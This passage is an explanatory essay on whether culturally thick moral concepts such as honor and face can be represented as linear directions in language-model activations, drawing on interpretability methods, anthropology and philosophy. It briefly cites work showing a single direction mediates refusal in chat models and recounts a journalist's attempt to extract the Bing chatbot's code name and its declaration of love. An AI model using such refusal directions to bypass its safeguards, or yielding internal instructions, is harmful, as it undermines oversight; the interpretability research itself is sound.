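# Can culturally thick moral concepts be captured as linear directions in activation space?

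## Thick concepts and directions in activation space

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. While it runs, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of those lists, so an observer can use a weighted sum of the numbers to tell, for example, whether a sentence is positive or negative. The claim that models represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. It is much less clear whether the hypothesis holds for moral concepts such as honor and face, which get their meaning from a whole way of life. Nobody appears to have published a study that extracts and tests a direction for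 either one, so any answer has to rest on related evidence.

It is not obvious whether culturally thick moral concepts can be captured as linear directions. Anyone who reads English can sort film reviews into positive and negative without knowing much about films or the reviewer. Lee and colleagues list film-review sentiment among the concepts that are linear, based on evidence from three small models.

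The other case is a man who refuses to fight a duel and may have dishonored himself by refusing. In South Carolina in 1838, he usually had. *The Code of Honor*, a rule book published that year by John Lyde Wilson, a former governor of the state, required a challenged man to accept once negotiation had ended. If he would not fight, the other side could "post" him, which meant putting up a notice of his conduct where men of his class would read it. Yet Wilson also listed people whose notes a gentleman could refuse without dishonor, including a minor, a lunatic, a man in his dotage and a man who had already been posted. Refusing a challenger as a social inferior was riskier. It also insulted the challenger's second, the friend who acted for him, so the second had to offer to fight in his place and to post anyone who refused him too.

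Six years later the British Navy had a different rule. In June 1844 The Freemasons' Quarterly Review's *Masonic Chit-Chat* reprinted a new Admiralty order that forbade officers to send or accept challenges within the fleet. Under the order, an officer who refuses to fight because he has accepted an apology or referred the quarrel to his captain "will be deemed to have acted honourably". Opinion was still unsettled. In a Commons debate that March, Hansard records one member quoting a Colonel Thomas, who wrote on the eve of the duel that killed him that few men had the moral courage "to stem the tide of public scorn". The same speaker praised a colleague's "manliness" for saying that nothing would make him accept a challenge. The outward act of refusing is the same in every case, but its effect on a man's honor depends on who challenged him and whose rules were in force.

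### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers call an evaluative concept thin when it has little descriptive content, as *good* and *wrong* do. A thick concept, such as *cruel*, *tactful* or *honorable*, combines evaluation with substantial description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with selfishness. Calling an act bad tells us almost nothing about what happened, but calling it selfish implies that the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Max calls Jane courageous, which both commends her and describes her as willing to face risk. *Positive*, as a label for a film review, is near the thin end because it gives a verdict without describing the film.

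The word "thick" came into ethics through an example from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one in an involuntary twitch and the other as a conspiratorial signal to a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) retold the example in *The Interpretation of Cultures* and explained that, unlike the twitcher, the winker signals on purpose, to a particular person, with a particular message, under a code the group already shares, and without the others noticing. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and if he is unsure of his mimicry he may first rehearse at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. Ryle's thin description covers only that movement, while a thick description says whether the boy is twitching, winking, parodying or rehearsing. Geertz thought that ethnography consisted in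 working out thick descriptions.

Thick description, as Ryle and Geertz meant it, need not involve evaluation. Bernard Williams added evaluation in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the 1985 book that gave thick concepts their name. He was interested in notions like treachery, brutality and courage, which "seem to express a union of fact and value". He called their application "world-guided" because what somebody did settles whether it was treachery, and people who have learned the concept can agree about new cases. It is also "action-guiding" because somebody often has a reason to act when the concept applies. The idea is older than the name, since R. M. Hare had already distinguished primarily from secondarily evaluative words in 1952. Hare also thought that the factual and evaluative parts of such a word can be separated by analysis, which Williams denied.

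Williams's thick concepts retain some of Geertz's emphasis on culture, since many of them carry culturally specific information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Two societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it, and *chaste* plays a role only within a certain kind of sexual morality. In *Thickness and Theory*, T. M. Scanlon (2003) lists honor among the concepts whose content reflects "the distinctive character of particular social worlds". Samuel Scheffler observed that the concepts of ordinary moral theory, such as consent or a right to privacy, also have plenty of empirical content, so thick and thin concepts may differ only in degree. Scanlon replies that thickness is primarily a matter of how rich an evaluative perspective the concept involves, and that the empirical detail follows from this.

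The reply fits honor fairly well. Wilson's exemptions make sense to a reader who sees the duel as the Library of Congress (2016) describes it, a "rule-bound affair of honor among men of equal social standing", because a child or a man in public disgrace could not meet a gentleman on those terms. Without that background, the exemptions look like an unrelated list of facts about challengers. A culturally thick concept, then, is a thick concept whose correct use depends on the roles, rules and practices of a particular society. *Dishonored* depends heavily on these, much more than *selfish* does.

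### Activation vectors, directions and projection

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Each layer updates these vectors, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, so by the middle of the stack the vector for "refused" can carry information about who had challenged whom. An activation vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 2 7B. Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the same arithmetic works in both.

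A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space that researchers propose as the representation of one concept. Lee and colleagues trace much of the idea's appeal to a 2013 finding about word vectors in an earlier kind of language model. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from that for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if the same step separated each male word from its female counterpart.

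Suppose, to keep the sums short, that a model had only three dimensions, and that somebody proposed the direction **v** = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) for positive sentiment. Its length is 1, because 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. At the last token of a glowing review the model holds the activation vector **a** = (6, 3, 6). The projection of **a** on **v** is their dot product, which we get by multiplying matching entries and adding up:

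**a · v** = (6 × 2/3) + (3 × 2/3) + (6 × 1/3) = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8

A hostile review might produce (−2, −1, 3), with a projection of −4/3 − 2/3 + 1 = −1. Researchers read the projection as how strongly the concept is present, so they would read the first review as far more positive than the second. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this operation to morality. It derives axes from short moral vignettes and projects activations onto them.

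A projection grows with both the length of the activation vector and its alignment with the direction. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Here **a** has length √(36 + 9 + 36) = 9, so its cosine similarity with **v** is 8/9, or about 0.89. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare a model's directions for categories of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, with one another. Lee and colleagues note that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so a low cosine between a fairness direction and a loyalty direction is weak evidence that the model has organized the two as separate concerns.

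Projecting a vector onto a direction keeps one number and drops everything perpendicular to that direction. The vector (3, 9, 0) is far from (6, 3, 6), yet its projection on **v** is also 8 (2 + 6 + 0). This loss does little harm with film reviews, since praise for the acting and praise for the script both count as praise. With a question of honor such as the refused duel, the dropped part might be what represents the challenger's standing and the rules in force.

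Most of the evidence about directions comes from four tools. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to test whether the output changes as predicted. Ablation removes a component or direction from the activations, to test whether the output depends on it. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set.

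All four have had some success. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* cites two precedents. Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced gender bias in word vectors in 2016 by projecting out a direction, and Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up shifted the model's answers toward the bridge. Neither the bridge nor refusal is much like honor, which depends on the standing of the people involved.

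### Four standards of capture

When somebody claims that a direction captures a concept, the claim can mean at least four things:

1. Readout: an observer can read the concept off the direction.
2. Use: the model itself uses that direction when it produces its output.
3. Stability: the direction holds across contexts and languages.
4. Sufficiency: the direction contains all that competent use of the concept requires.

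Readout is the easiest to show. It requires a probe or a projection that correctly sorts labeled examples, including examples not used to find the direction. But a negative result can mislead, because it may reflect the choice of label. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99 percent at the fourth layer. The information was already in linear form, but relative to the player whose turn it was. A probe for "dishonored" could fail for a similar reason if a model represents something closer to "dishonored in the eyes of these people".

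Activations can contain information that doesn't affect anything the model writes, so separate evidence is needed that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues draw a similar distinction, taken from Park and colleagues (2024), between measuring a concept with a linear probe and changing it with a steering vector. If the model uses the dishonor direction in the duel example, steering toward dishonor should make it write that the man's friends avoid him, and ablating the direction should make it worse at telling a coward from a man who sends back a lunatic's note. If neither happens, the probe has found a correlate that the model doesn't use, at least in that task.

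Directions that do well on one test often prove unstable across others. GloVe word vectors solved 75 percent of analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen" on one test but fewer than 30 percent on a larger one. Lee and colleagues also warn that features with the same name may not be the same feature. They compare two studies of "gender", one about turning masculine nouns into feminine ones and the other about bias in sentences that mention a nurse. In their view, a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a specific model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset.

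Stability is harder to define for culturally thick concepts. A direction that marks every refusal as dishonor, including the naval officer's, is stable but useless. Ideally, the direction would stay fixed while an act's projection onto it changed with the society's rules, so that the same refusal projects toward dishonor in Charleston and toward honor in the fleet. The two societies may also have different concepts under one word, as the philosophers allow for courage. In that case, a model with one shared direction instead of two would misrepresent them.

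Sufficiency is the strictest test. One number is nearly enough to represent how positive a film review is. For honor, we have to distinguish the verdict from the knowledge used to reach it. A model might work out the challenger's rank and the local rules through a complicated process in its early layers, then represent the verdict along one direction in a later layer. That direction could pass the tests for readout, use and stability even if the knowledge needed to classify new cases is elsewhere in the model.

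How much competent use of a concept requires is partly a philosophical question. Williams describes an observer who can follow a community's use of a concept and predict it in new cases without sharing the community's values, provided he grasps in imagination what the concept is for. Alexander Hamilton was such an observer in his own society. Before his fatal 1804 duel with Aaron Burr, he set out his reasons against fighting. According to the National Park Service, he fought anyway because he believed his future usefulness in public life depended on "a conformity with public prejudice in this particular". He knew how others would judge a refusal, even though he considered their view a prejudice. This kind of competence does not require approval, so a direction can meet the fourth standard without the model endorsing any code of honor.

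Geertz might have objected to looking for such a thing inside a model. He held that culture is public and does not exist in anybody's head, and he rejected Ward Goodenough's definition of it as whatever one must know or believe "to operate in a manner acceptable to its members". Geertz complained that attempts to write that knowledge out as rules left people arguing over whether the result was what the locals really think or only a clever simulation. The objection has force against a theory of culture but less against the fourth standard, which concerns only competence. A simulation that kept getting new cases right, for both the insulted midshipman and the Carolina gentleman, would count as competent. It is still unknown whether one direction could hold everything such a simulation needs.

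## Honor and face as anthropologists describe them

To say what a competent simulation would need, we have to know what people keep track of when they judge each other's honor or face. Most accounts of honor start with Julian Pitt-Rivers, a British anthropologist who did fieldwork around the Andalusian town of Grazalema between 1949 and 1953. In a handbook chapter on cultures of honor, Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2019) quote his 1965 definition of honor as a person's value in his own eyes and in the eyes of his society. By this definition, a person needs both self-respect and other people's acknowledgment of the worth he claims.

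### A claim that others have to pay

Pitt-Rivers (1968), in the encyclopedia entry *Honor*, broke honor down into steps. A person feels entitled to respect and claims it through his conduct, and other people then grant or refuse it. They grant it in ordinary ways, such as using a title, returning an invitation or letting him go first. A refusal dishonors only someone who has made a claim, since a man "cannot be denied precedence if he prefers to go last".

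Claims to rank can arise where nobody had made them before. Pitt-Rivers (1977), in *Honor and Social Status in Andalusia*, describes the visit of an image of Our Lady of Fatima to a small town. People there normally sat or stood in church as they liked, but this time the organizers reserved seats for the leading citizens, so a chair near the image became a mark of rank. Nobody had the authority to say who outranked whom, the priest stayed out of it, and several families quarreled over their places.

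When someone openly rejects a person's claim to honor, that person has to respond. Under the dueling codes that spread from the courts of Renaissance Italy, an affront put a man's honor in doubt, and he restored it by showing that he was ready to fight, whether he won or lost.

The honor a person can claim also depends on sex. The Andalusian townspeople expected a man to defend himself and his family, and a woman to guard her sexual purity. They thought blushing proper in a woman and ridiculous in a man. A woman who took to violence lost her *vergüenza* (shame, in the sense of a proper concern for her reputation). A man's honor depended on the conduct of his mother, sisters, wife and daughters, so anyone who wanted to hurt him insulted them. Pitt-Rivers (1997) warned in *Honour* that "I am your father" is the crudest provocation in Mexico, because the speaker is claiming to have raped the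 other man's mother. He admitted that he had heard it only behind the target's back. None of the words in "I am your father" is negative, and in most settings the sentence is affectionate or informative.

A man's rank also affects whether his conduct dishonors him. Young men in these towns used to punish marital scandals with a *vito*, a serenade of cowbells, catcalls and obscene songs. Most of the cases Pitt-Rivers recorded involved a man who had left his wife for another woman. The singers gave him the horns of a *cabrón*, a word that educated Spaniards used only for a man whose wife was unfaithful. The upper class never suffered a *vito*. A rich man could afford two households, so taking a mistress did not mean that he had abandoned his family, and it even counted as proof of his masculinity. The people whom the town called shameless also escaped the *vito*, because they had no honor left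 to lose. A record of *vitos* alone would therefore not distinguish the richest men in town from its beggars and petty thieves.

### One English word for many local terms

Anthropologists had come to treat honor and shame as the characteristic values of Mediterranean societies. Michael Herzfeld, an anthropologist who worked in Greek villages, objected in *Honour and Shame* (1980) that "honor" lumps together local terms that people use in different ways. In *Barren Ground*, Coombe (1990) takes from Herzfeld's article the point that judgments of honor in most of these societies are contentious and never final, and that a town's peasants may understand the term differently from its gentry. In a later essay, *Looking both ways*, Herzfeld has the ethnographer begin by identifying the local terms and codes of social interaction.

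*How do I translate the Greek word filotimo?* (2016), a blog post by a writer on Greek linguistics, contrasts two Greek words that an English translator might render as "honor". *Timi* is bound up with chastity. *Filotimo* is the honor that people gain by meeting their social obligations, largely by being considerate. A seduced daughter could lose her *timi* without having neglected any of the duties that *filotimo* involves. The Andalusians' remarks about shame are harder still to translate because they often used only a pronoun for it, so that a person who had "lost it" had lost her shame. A search for sentences containing "honor" would miss all of these remarks.

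Some societies also honor opposite kinds of conduct in different people. *Veiled Sentiments* (Lila Abu-Lughod, 1986) describes the Awlad Ali, Bedouin in Egypt's Western Desert. They admire independence and self-mastery, which come most easily to men with property and dependents. Women and junior men cannot claim this independence, but they can win respect through *hasham*, a modesty that includes deferring to those above them. The deference has to look voluntary, since people despise anyone who submits out of fear. Among trusted friends, the same people recite short poems about love and grief, feelings that would damage their standing if they expressed them openly. In Abu-Lughod's account, the Awlad Ali respect both ways of speaking in their proper settings, and she did not treat the poems as the truth behind a false front.

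Stewart (2000) disputes the claim that translation fails. In *What Is Honor?*, he studied Bedouin law and concluded that any speaker of a major European language who learned the Bedouin's language would translate *'ard* as "honor". A man loses his *'ard* if he abandons his companions in a fight, a rule that a Carolina duelist would have understood. He also loses it if he breaks a promise made "in his *'ard*", but a foreigner has to learn which promises those are. Stewart is probably right that "honor" is the best English word, but a newcomer who relies on it may judge the clearest cases correctly and still get wrong many of the others, which were the cases that worried Herzfeld.

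Pitt-Rivers thought that the principles of honor were universal but that societies expressed them in different ways, from head-hunting to financial skill. This leaves room for a concept with a common structure and very different local contents. Sacchi and Viazzo recount that anthropologists lost interest in honor and shame as distinctively Mediterranean values during the 1990s. Feminist anthropologists had complained that the usual generalizations mirrored an abstract ideology remote from daily life. They still wanted to study that ideology, because men and women shared it to varying degrees and it affected how they behaved.

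### Face in China and in general

The English phrase "to lose face" comes from Chinese, which has two words for face. Hu Hsien Chin's classic *The Chinese Concepts of "Face"* (1944) explains the difference. *Lian* is the community's confidence in a person's moral character. A decent person has it whatever his income, and someone who loses it can hardly live among his neighbors. *Mianzi* is prestige, which people build up through success and display. Friends can give a man *mianzi*, and he can use theirs, but nobody can lend him *lian*. In Hu's terms, a merchant who cheats a widow may lose his *lian* and still have plenty of *mianzi*.

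David Ho, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, found this division too neat. In *On the Concept of Face* (1976), he pointed out that Chinese speakers use the two words interchangeably in some contexts, and that *mianzi* has some moral content too. He defined face as the respect or deference that a person can claim from others because of his position in a social network and how well he has filled that position. A magistrate therefore has more face to lose than his clerk, and can lose it by doing things the clerk could do without comment. People can also lose face through someone else's conduct, as parents do when a child disgraces them. The definition is close to Pitt-Rivers's account of honor, since both involve a claimant, an audience and a social position that limits what the person can claim.

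The sociologist Erving Goffman's *On Face-Work* (1955) made face a general concept of social science. He defined it as the positive value that a person effectively claims through the "line" others take him to be following during a particular contact. He located face in the flow of events, not inside the person. Anyone who speaks risks not being listened to, and everyone present must then work to limit the embarrassment. Qi (2017), in *Reconstructing the concept of face in cultural sociology*, observes that few readers notice the footnote in which Goffman acknowledges his Chinese source. Goffman's face can be won or lost in a single encounter, whereas the Chinese *lian* is a standing that a person keeps for years.

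Scholars have long argued about whether face is especially Chinese. Ho (1980), in *Face and Stereotyped Notions About Chinese Face Behavior*, reviewed the Chinese and Western literature on the question and found serious conceptual and methodological problems, particularly ethnocentric bias.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson went furthest toward a universal theory. In *Politeness* (1987) they started from two wants that they attributed to competent adults everywhere, the wish for approval and the wish to act without interference. Requests, criticisms and refusals threaten one or both. The size of the threat, W, is a sum:

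W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition the act is in that culture. Suppose we score each from 1 to 5. Asking a close friend for a pen might score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while asking a new boss for a loan might score 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. The higher the total, the more apology and indirectness the speaker will use. The formula is the same in every culture, but the three values differ.

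Brown and Levinson's theory of face is the most convenient one for anyone looking for a direction, because it uses a weighted sum, which is what a linear probe computes. Yoshiko Matsumoto disputed the theory in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face* (1988). A Japanese speaker cannot say even "today is Saturday" without choosing a verb form that reflects her relationship to the listener. The sentence imposes on nobody, so there is no threat for the polite form to soften. Matsumoto argued that Japanese speakers attend mainly to their place in a group, and that Brown and Levinson had built their theory around an individual guarding his own territory. Her example undermines the claim that speakers are always managing a threat, though distance and power still help explain which verb form they pick.

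### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists turned these ethnographies into a comparison between types of culture. Angela Leung and Dov Cohen set out the usual version in 2011, in *Within- and Between-Culture Variation*. In a dignity culture, people think everyone has a worth that others cannot take away. In an honor culture, a person has to claim his worth and defend it. In a face culture, worth also depends on others, but someone who retaliates damages his own standing further. Leung and Cohen ran two experiments on helpfulness and honesty with participants from all three backgrounds. The type of person who behaved best in one culture was the type least likely to do so in another, so the same measure of a person's attitude to honor did not predict the same conduct everywhere.

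Other psychologists asked people directly what honor means. In *Cultural Prototypes and Dimensions of Honor* (2014), Cross, Uskul and colleagues had people in Turkey and the northern United States list its features, and the two groups produced substantially different lists. But when other participants rated the features, the ratings in both countries fell into the same three dimensions: self-respect, moral behavior, and social status and respect. In-Mind's *Honor and Emotion* describes a study of several hundred people aged 7 to 23 in Spain and the Netherlands. Integrity was among the most important bases of honor in both countries, and even the seven-year-olds said that honor meant keeping your word and telling the truth. Cultures varied most over family honor, which any relative can raise or ruin. According to In-Mind's *Family Honour and the Purity of the Family's Essence*, an earlier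 comparison had found stronger honor concerns among Spanish than Dutch participants.

These results give some support to the idea that honor has a common core. But they come from people describing honor in the abstract, and the ethnographers disagree mostly about particular cases. A Turk and an American might both say that honor involves social respect and still disagree about whether a remark at a wedding was an insult.

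Two projects from the 2020s study something closer to actual quarrels. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) contains role-played disputes from 4,061 participants in more than 75 countries. The buyer, who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, insists that the wrong one came. The seller insists that it was the right one, and each learns that the other has posted a damaging review. Beforehand, participants rated 18 statements about their own culture, such as "People must always be ready to defend their honor." They also divided 100 points among a refund, an apology and the fate of the two reviews, which showed how much an apology mattered to each person. Anyone who had no human partner after seven minutes argued with GPT-4 instead. A first analysis supported the theory that anger in a dispute leads to more anger, and it showed cultural differences in how people express emotion.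 The dialogues could be useful for testing language models because they record each dispute turn by turn, along with what both sides wanted.

Kim and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis*, tested Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's 1996 claim about the American South. Nisbett and Cohen had put Northern and Southern students in situations where they would feel diminished, and the Southerners reacted more strongly, though nobody became violent. Kim and Guerzhoy studied arguments on a Reddit debating forum. They used GPT-3.5 to sort users by region and to detect personal attacks, which it did with 96 percent accuracy on a test set. Southerners and others were equally likely to reply to an attack, at 51.4 percent. Among those who replied, Southerners attacked back 25.3 percent of the time and the others 20.6 percent. The odds ratio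 was 1.2 in a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual users.

The difference is real but small, and most Southerners who replied did not attack back. Region is also a rough proxy for belonging to a culture of honor, as Kim and Guerzhoy acknowledge. A direction that separated Southern from non-Southern posts might reflect this average difference, along with differences in dialect and topic, without encoding anything about when an insult calls for a reply.

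### What "embedded in a practice" means

Coombe describes honor as embedded in a "form of life", a phrase from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Rules help illustrate the point. People could drive without speed limits, but nobody could checkmate anyone without the rules of chess. Philosophers call rules of this second kind constitutive. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives bowing as an example, since bending at the waist expresses respect only where people have a practice of greeting each other that way. Similarly, a notice on a wall could "post" a Carolina gentleman only because his peers treated such notices as a public verdict on him.

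When neighbors call a man shameless and stop greeting him, they describe his standing and also lower it. A critic who calls a film dull doesn't change the film. Whether the label "dishonored" is correct may therefore depend on what the neighbors do next, which is one reason it is harder to attach to a text than "positive" or "negative".

Pitt-Rivers learned that knowing only the facts helps little. A young woman in the town had told him that she could answer to her nickname in the street without dishonor. When someone on the road challenged him to identify himself one dark night, he answered "the Englishman", which was what everyone called him, and got a lecture on "how we behave here". He had inferred from her remark that he could announce himself by a nickname, but people in the town never did that, and she would not have done it either.

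A system that stores a rule as a sentence can make the same mistake. Edelman and colleagues argue that a system aligned with human norms must do more than represent their content. The way it acquires a norm must also be tied, in a structured way, to what a community practices or accepts. Otherwise it may pick up a fashion that nobody regards as binding, or a principle too vague to guide action. For example, a model could store both Wilson's code and the British Navy's 1844 order word for word without representing which one the officers at a given table still followed.

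Edelman and colleagues are concerned with alignment, but we need only competence here. Williams's outside observer shows that competence does not require accepting the norms. A competent model would still need information about which rules people follow, and since it learns mainly from text, it has to infer those rules from how people write about each other.

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, argue that language models have learned a good deal of this. They propose a joint field in which scholars of culture and computer scientists would study how models represent the relation between language and culture. Their test case is a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When Roose asked for its internal code name, the chatbot refused but apologized and gave a reason, which is considerate under Brown and Levinson's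 theory. Roose later ignored several of its questions without apologizing, which is inconsiderate under the same theory.

They suggest three subjects for the new field. The first is relativity, or how far a language shapes what its speakers have to express, as with Matsumoto's verb forms. The second is variation among speakers of one language. The third is indexicality, the way a form of words points to a role or relationship. The Andalusians addressed a member of the upper class as "Don" and a respected old man of the common people as "Señor", so the title alone showed a person's social position. A study of honor or face could reasonably look for indexicality inside a model.

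The paper's evidence comes entirely from the transcript. Jones and colleagues concede that their explanation of the chatbot's declaration of love for Roose must remain conjecture unless they can inspect the model's internals. The polite refusal shows that the model could produce the right form in American English, but it doesn't show whether the model had anything like a variable for rank or distance, or only tended to apologize when refusing.

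### One insult and what it depends on

Suppose two men of the same class, Marco and Paolo, are drinking with friends in a town where gentlemen follow the dueling code. Marco calls Paolo a cheat, and Paolo says nothing. Under the rules Pitt-Rivers describes, the friends will take Paolo's silence for cowardice, and he will lose honor. Each row of the table changes one thing about the scene.

| What to track | Change to the scene | Result |
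|---|---|---|
| Who claims honor | Paolo does not claim a gentleman's honor | Marco has nothing to take from him |
| Who grants it | The friends think that Marco picks quarrels over nothing | Marco dishonors himself |
| Rank | Paolo is clearly Marco's superior | Silence shows contempt, and Marco loses honor |
| Role | Paolo is a priest or an invalid | A close kinsman may answer for him |
| Publicity | Nobody else hears the insult | Some authorities on the code see no affront |
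| Permitted replies | Paolo answers that Marco is lying | Marco has to issue the challenge, and Paolo chooses the weapons |

The reply in the last row looks odd because the code did not treat deception as dishonorable in itself. Pitt-Rivers explains that a man owed the truth to his superiors but not to his inferiors. Lying to an equal therefore treated him as an inferior and could also suggest that the liar was afraid to speak openly. Paolo's answer works because everyone at the table knows these rules.

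The rows also affect each other. Paolo saves his honor by offering to fight if the men are equals, but he lowers himself by fighting if he is the superior. A reply has no fixed value to add to his total, so a sum like Brown and Levinson's would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

Paolo's silence would ruin him only under the dueling code. The common people of a small Andalusian town had no custom of dueling, and they thought of themselves as equals who should not humiliate one another. At one midsummer fiesta, Juan el Cateto announced that he had more masculinity than all the Castaños put together, and the young men of the two families fought. The neighbors criticized both sides for spoiling the party. In the face cultures that Hale and colleagues describe, Paolo would do best to show no emotion, and in a dignity culture he could shrug off the quarrel.

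People may disagree on the verdict even within one town. Pitt-Rivers left it to public opinion to decide whether a silent man was a coward or too grand to care, and he noted that public opinion is far from firm. Coombe asks whose opinion this is. She reanalyzed John Campbell's 1964 study of the Sarakatsani, Greek shepherds, in which Campbell described family honor as everyone's foremost concern. Coombe thinks he had mostly described the view of the dominant adult men. His book also records women talking among themselves about their subjection to men and sympathizing with a bride-to-be who said she would bring a knife and castrate her husband. Her remark could be heard as a display of proper sexual shame or as a protest against the whole system. Coombe suspects that both may be true and that the women knew it. A model that gave the remark a single position on a scale of honor would lose one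 of these meanings.

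## Whether evaluation can be separated from description

Marco and Paolo's friends could agree on everything that happened at the table and still disagree about whether Paolo lost his honor. Perhaps a judgment of honor has two parts, a description of the event and a verdict on it, and the friends differ only over the verdict. If so, a model could represent honor with a general direction for good and bad plus some directions for the facts. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether thick concepts can be separated into these two parts. They mostly use examples such as *tactful*, which most readers already know how to apply.

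### The two-component analysis

The philosopher Debbie Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out the simplest proposal for splitting a thick concept. Let T be a descriptive property, meaning one that we can specify without evaluating anything. Then:

x is tactful if and only if x is T and x is good in virtue of being T.

Suppose that T is sparing someone's feelings. The shorter formula "x is T and x is good" would then count some acts as tactful that are not. For example, a doctor might hide a grave diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings, and the patient might go on holiday instead of into hospital and so avoid a fire on the ward. The lie spared his feelings and did him a great deal of good, so it meets both halves of the shorter formula. But nobody would call the lie tactful on the grounds that he avoided a fire. The full analysis excludes it, because sparing the patient's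 feelings is not what made it good.

R. M. Hare added that anyone who judges an act good for being T must, to be consistent, judge every other T act good as well. In his view, T alone determines which acts are tactful, and the evaluation adds only commendation. A person with no interest in tact could then learn to use the word correctly just by looking for T.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell denied in 1981 that anyone could learn an evaluative concept like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

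1. Suppose we can split an evaluative concept into a description that fits exactly the same cases and a separate attitude toward those cases.
2. Then someone could learn to pick out the cases from the description alone, without understanding the evaluation.
3. Nobody could learn to do this well enough to get new cases right.
4. So we cannot split the concept in this way.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. McDowell supports it by asking us to picture an outsider to a close-knit moral community, such as a person who cannot imagine the sexual morality behind the word *lewd*. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes a similar point from Margaret Little about cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite somebody to a party can all be cruel, but inflicting the pain of a spinal tap is not. Little thinks we cannot say what the cruel acts have in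 common without using the concept of cruelty.

McDowell explains this by suggesting that the acts may have nothing else in common. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect, but this does not imply that all cruel acts share a descriptive feature. However many cruel acts we describe in non-evaluative terms, those terms may give us no way of grouping "just such items together". Shapelessness is the thesis that the things an evaluative concept applies to share no pattern that we could state in non-evaluative terms. If the thesis is true, inventing a new word would not help, since there would be no descriptive similarity for it to name.

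Roberts thinks philosophers have overestimated what the argument about the outsider proves. It works against Hare, who held that the description alone decides which cases a concept covers, but not against people who separate the two parts and let the evaluation help decide. Simon Blackburn's example is people who say "fat" with a sneer. They may decline to say it of Pavarotti, even though he is fat, because his singing keeps them from feeling contempt for him.

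Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, who also defend separation, leave the description incomplete. In their analysis, a distribution is just if it is good and has certain properties that make any distribution good, but the meaning of *just* does not specify those properties. An outsider who knows only that the word applies to distributions cannot use it until they work out which distributions the insiders consider good. For courage, the description includes a second evaluation, because the agent has to accept a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm. A similar analysis of *dishonored* would have to mention an insult worth answering, and under Wilson's code a lunatic's challenge was not worth answering.

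### What irreducible thickness requires

Some philosophers reject all of these analyses and hold that thick concepts are irreducibly thick. Roberts argues that they must accept shapelessness and also make a further claim, because someone who thinks evaluation can be separated from description could accept shapelessness too.

Philosophers who think evaluation cannot be separated from description have to say that the features that make an act tactful vary without limit. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, and so can staying in it and drawing attention to yourself. Interrupting is usually impolite, but it is tactful if it stops the speaker from making a blunder. On this view, called particularism, we may know roughly that tact has something to do with other people's feelings, but we have to evaluate each case to find out which features count. Particularism goes with holism,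 the view that a feature that makes one act tactful may make no difference to another, or even make it tactless.

They also have to say that calling an act tactful evaluates it directly, rather than by calling it good. A tactful act could then be good, bad or neither. Roberts admits that this goes against a long tradition, including Hume's remark that such words "force an avowal" of merit. But ordinary usage gives the view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that *frugal*, normally a compliment, becomes a criticism when said of someone whose main job is providing hospitality. Others explain the switch by what the speaker means on that occasion rather than by what the word means.

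Roberts thinks neither side has a decisive argument about shapelessness, and does not claim to have proved that any concept is irreducibly thick. The view implies that two acts can share all their own descriptive features and yet only one be tactful, because their surroundings differ. Roberts thinks we might have to describe the whole world to guarantee the same verdict. The refused duels illustrate the first point but not obviously the second, since adding the challenger and the local rules to the description accounts for most of the difference between them.

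### Shapelessness outside ethics

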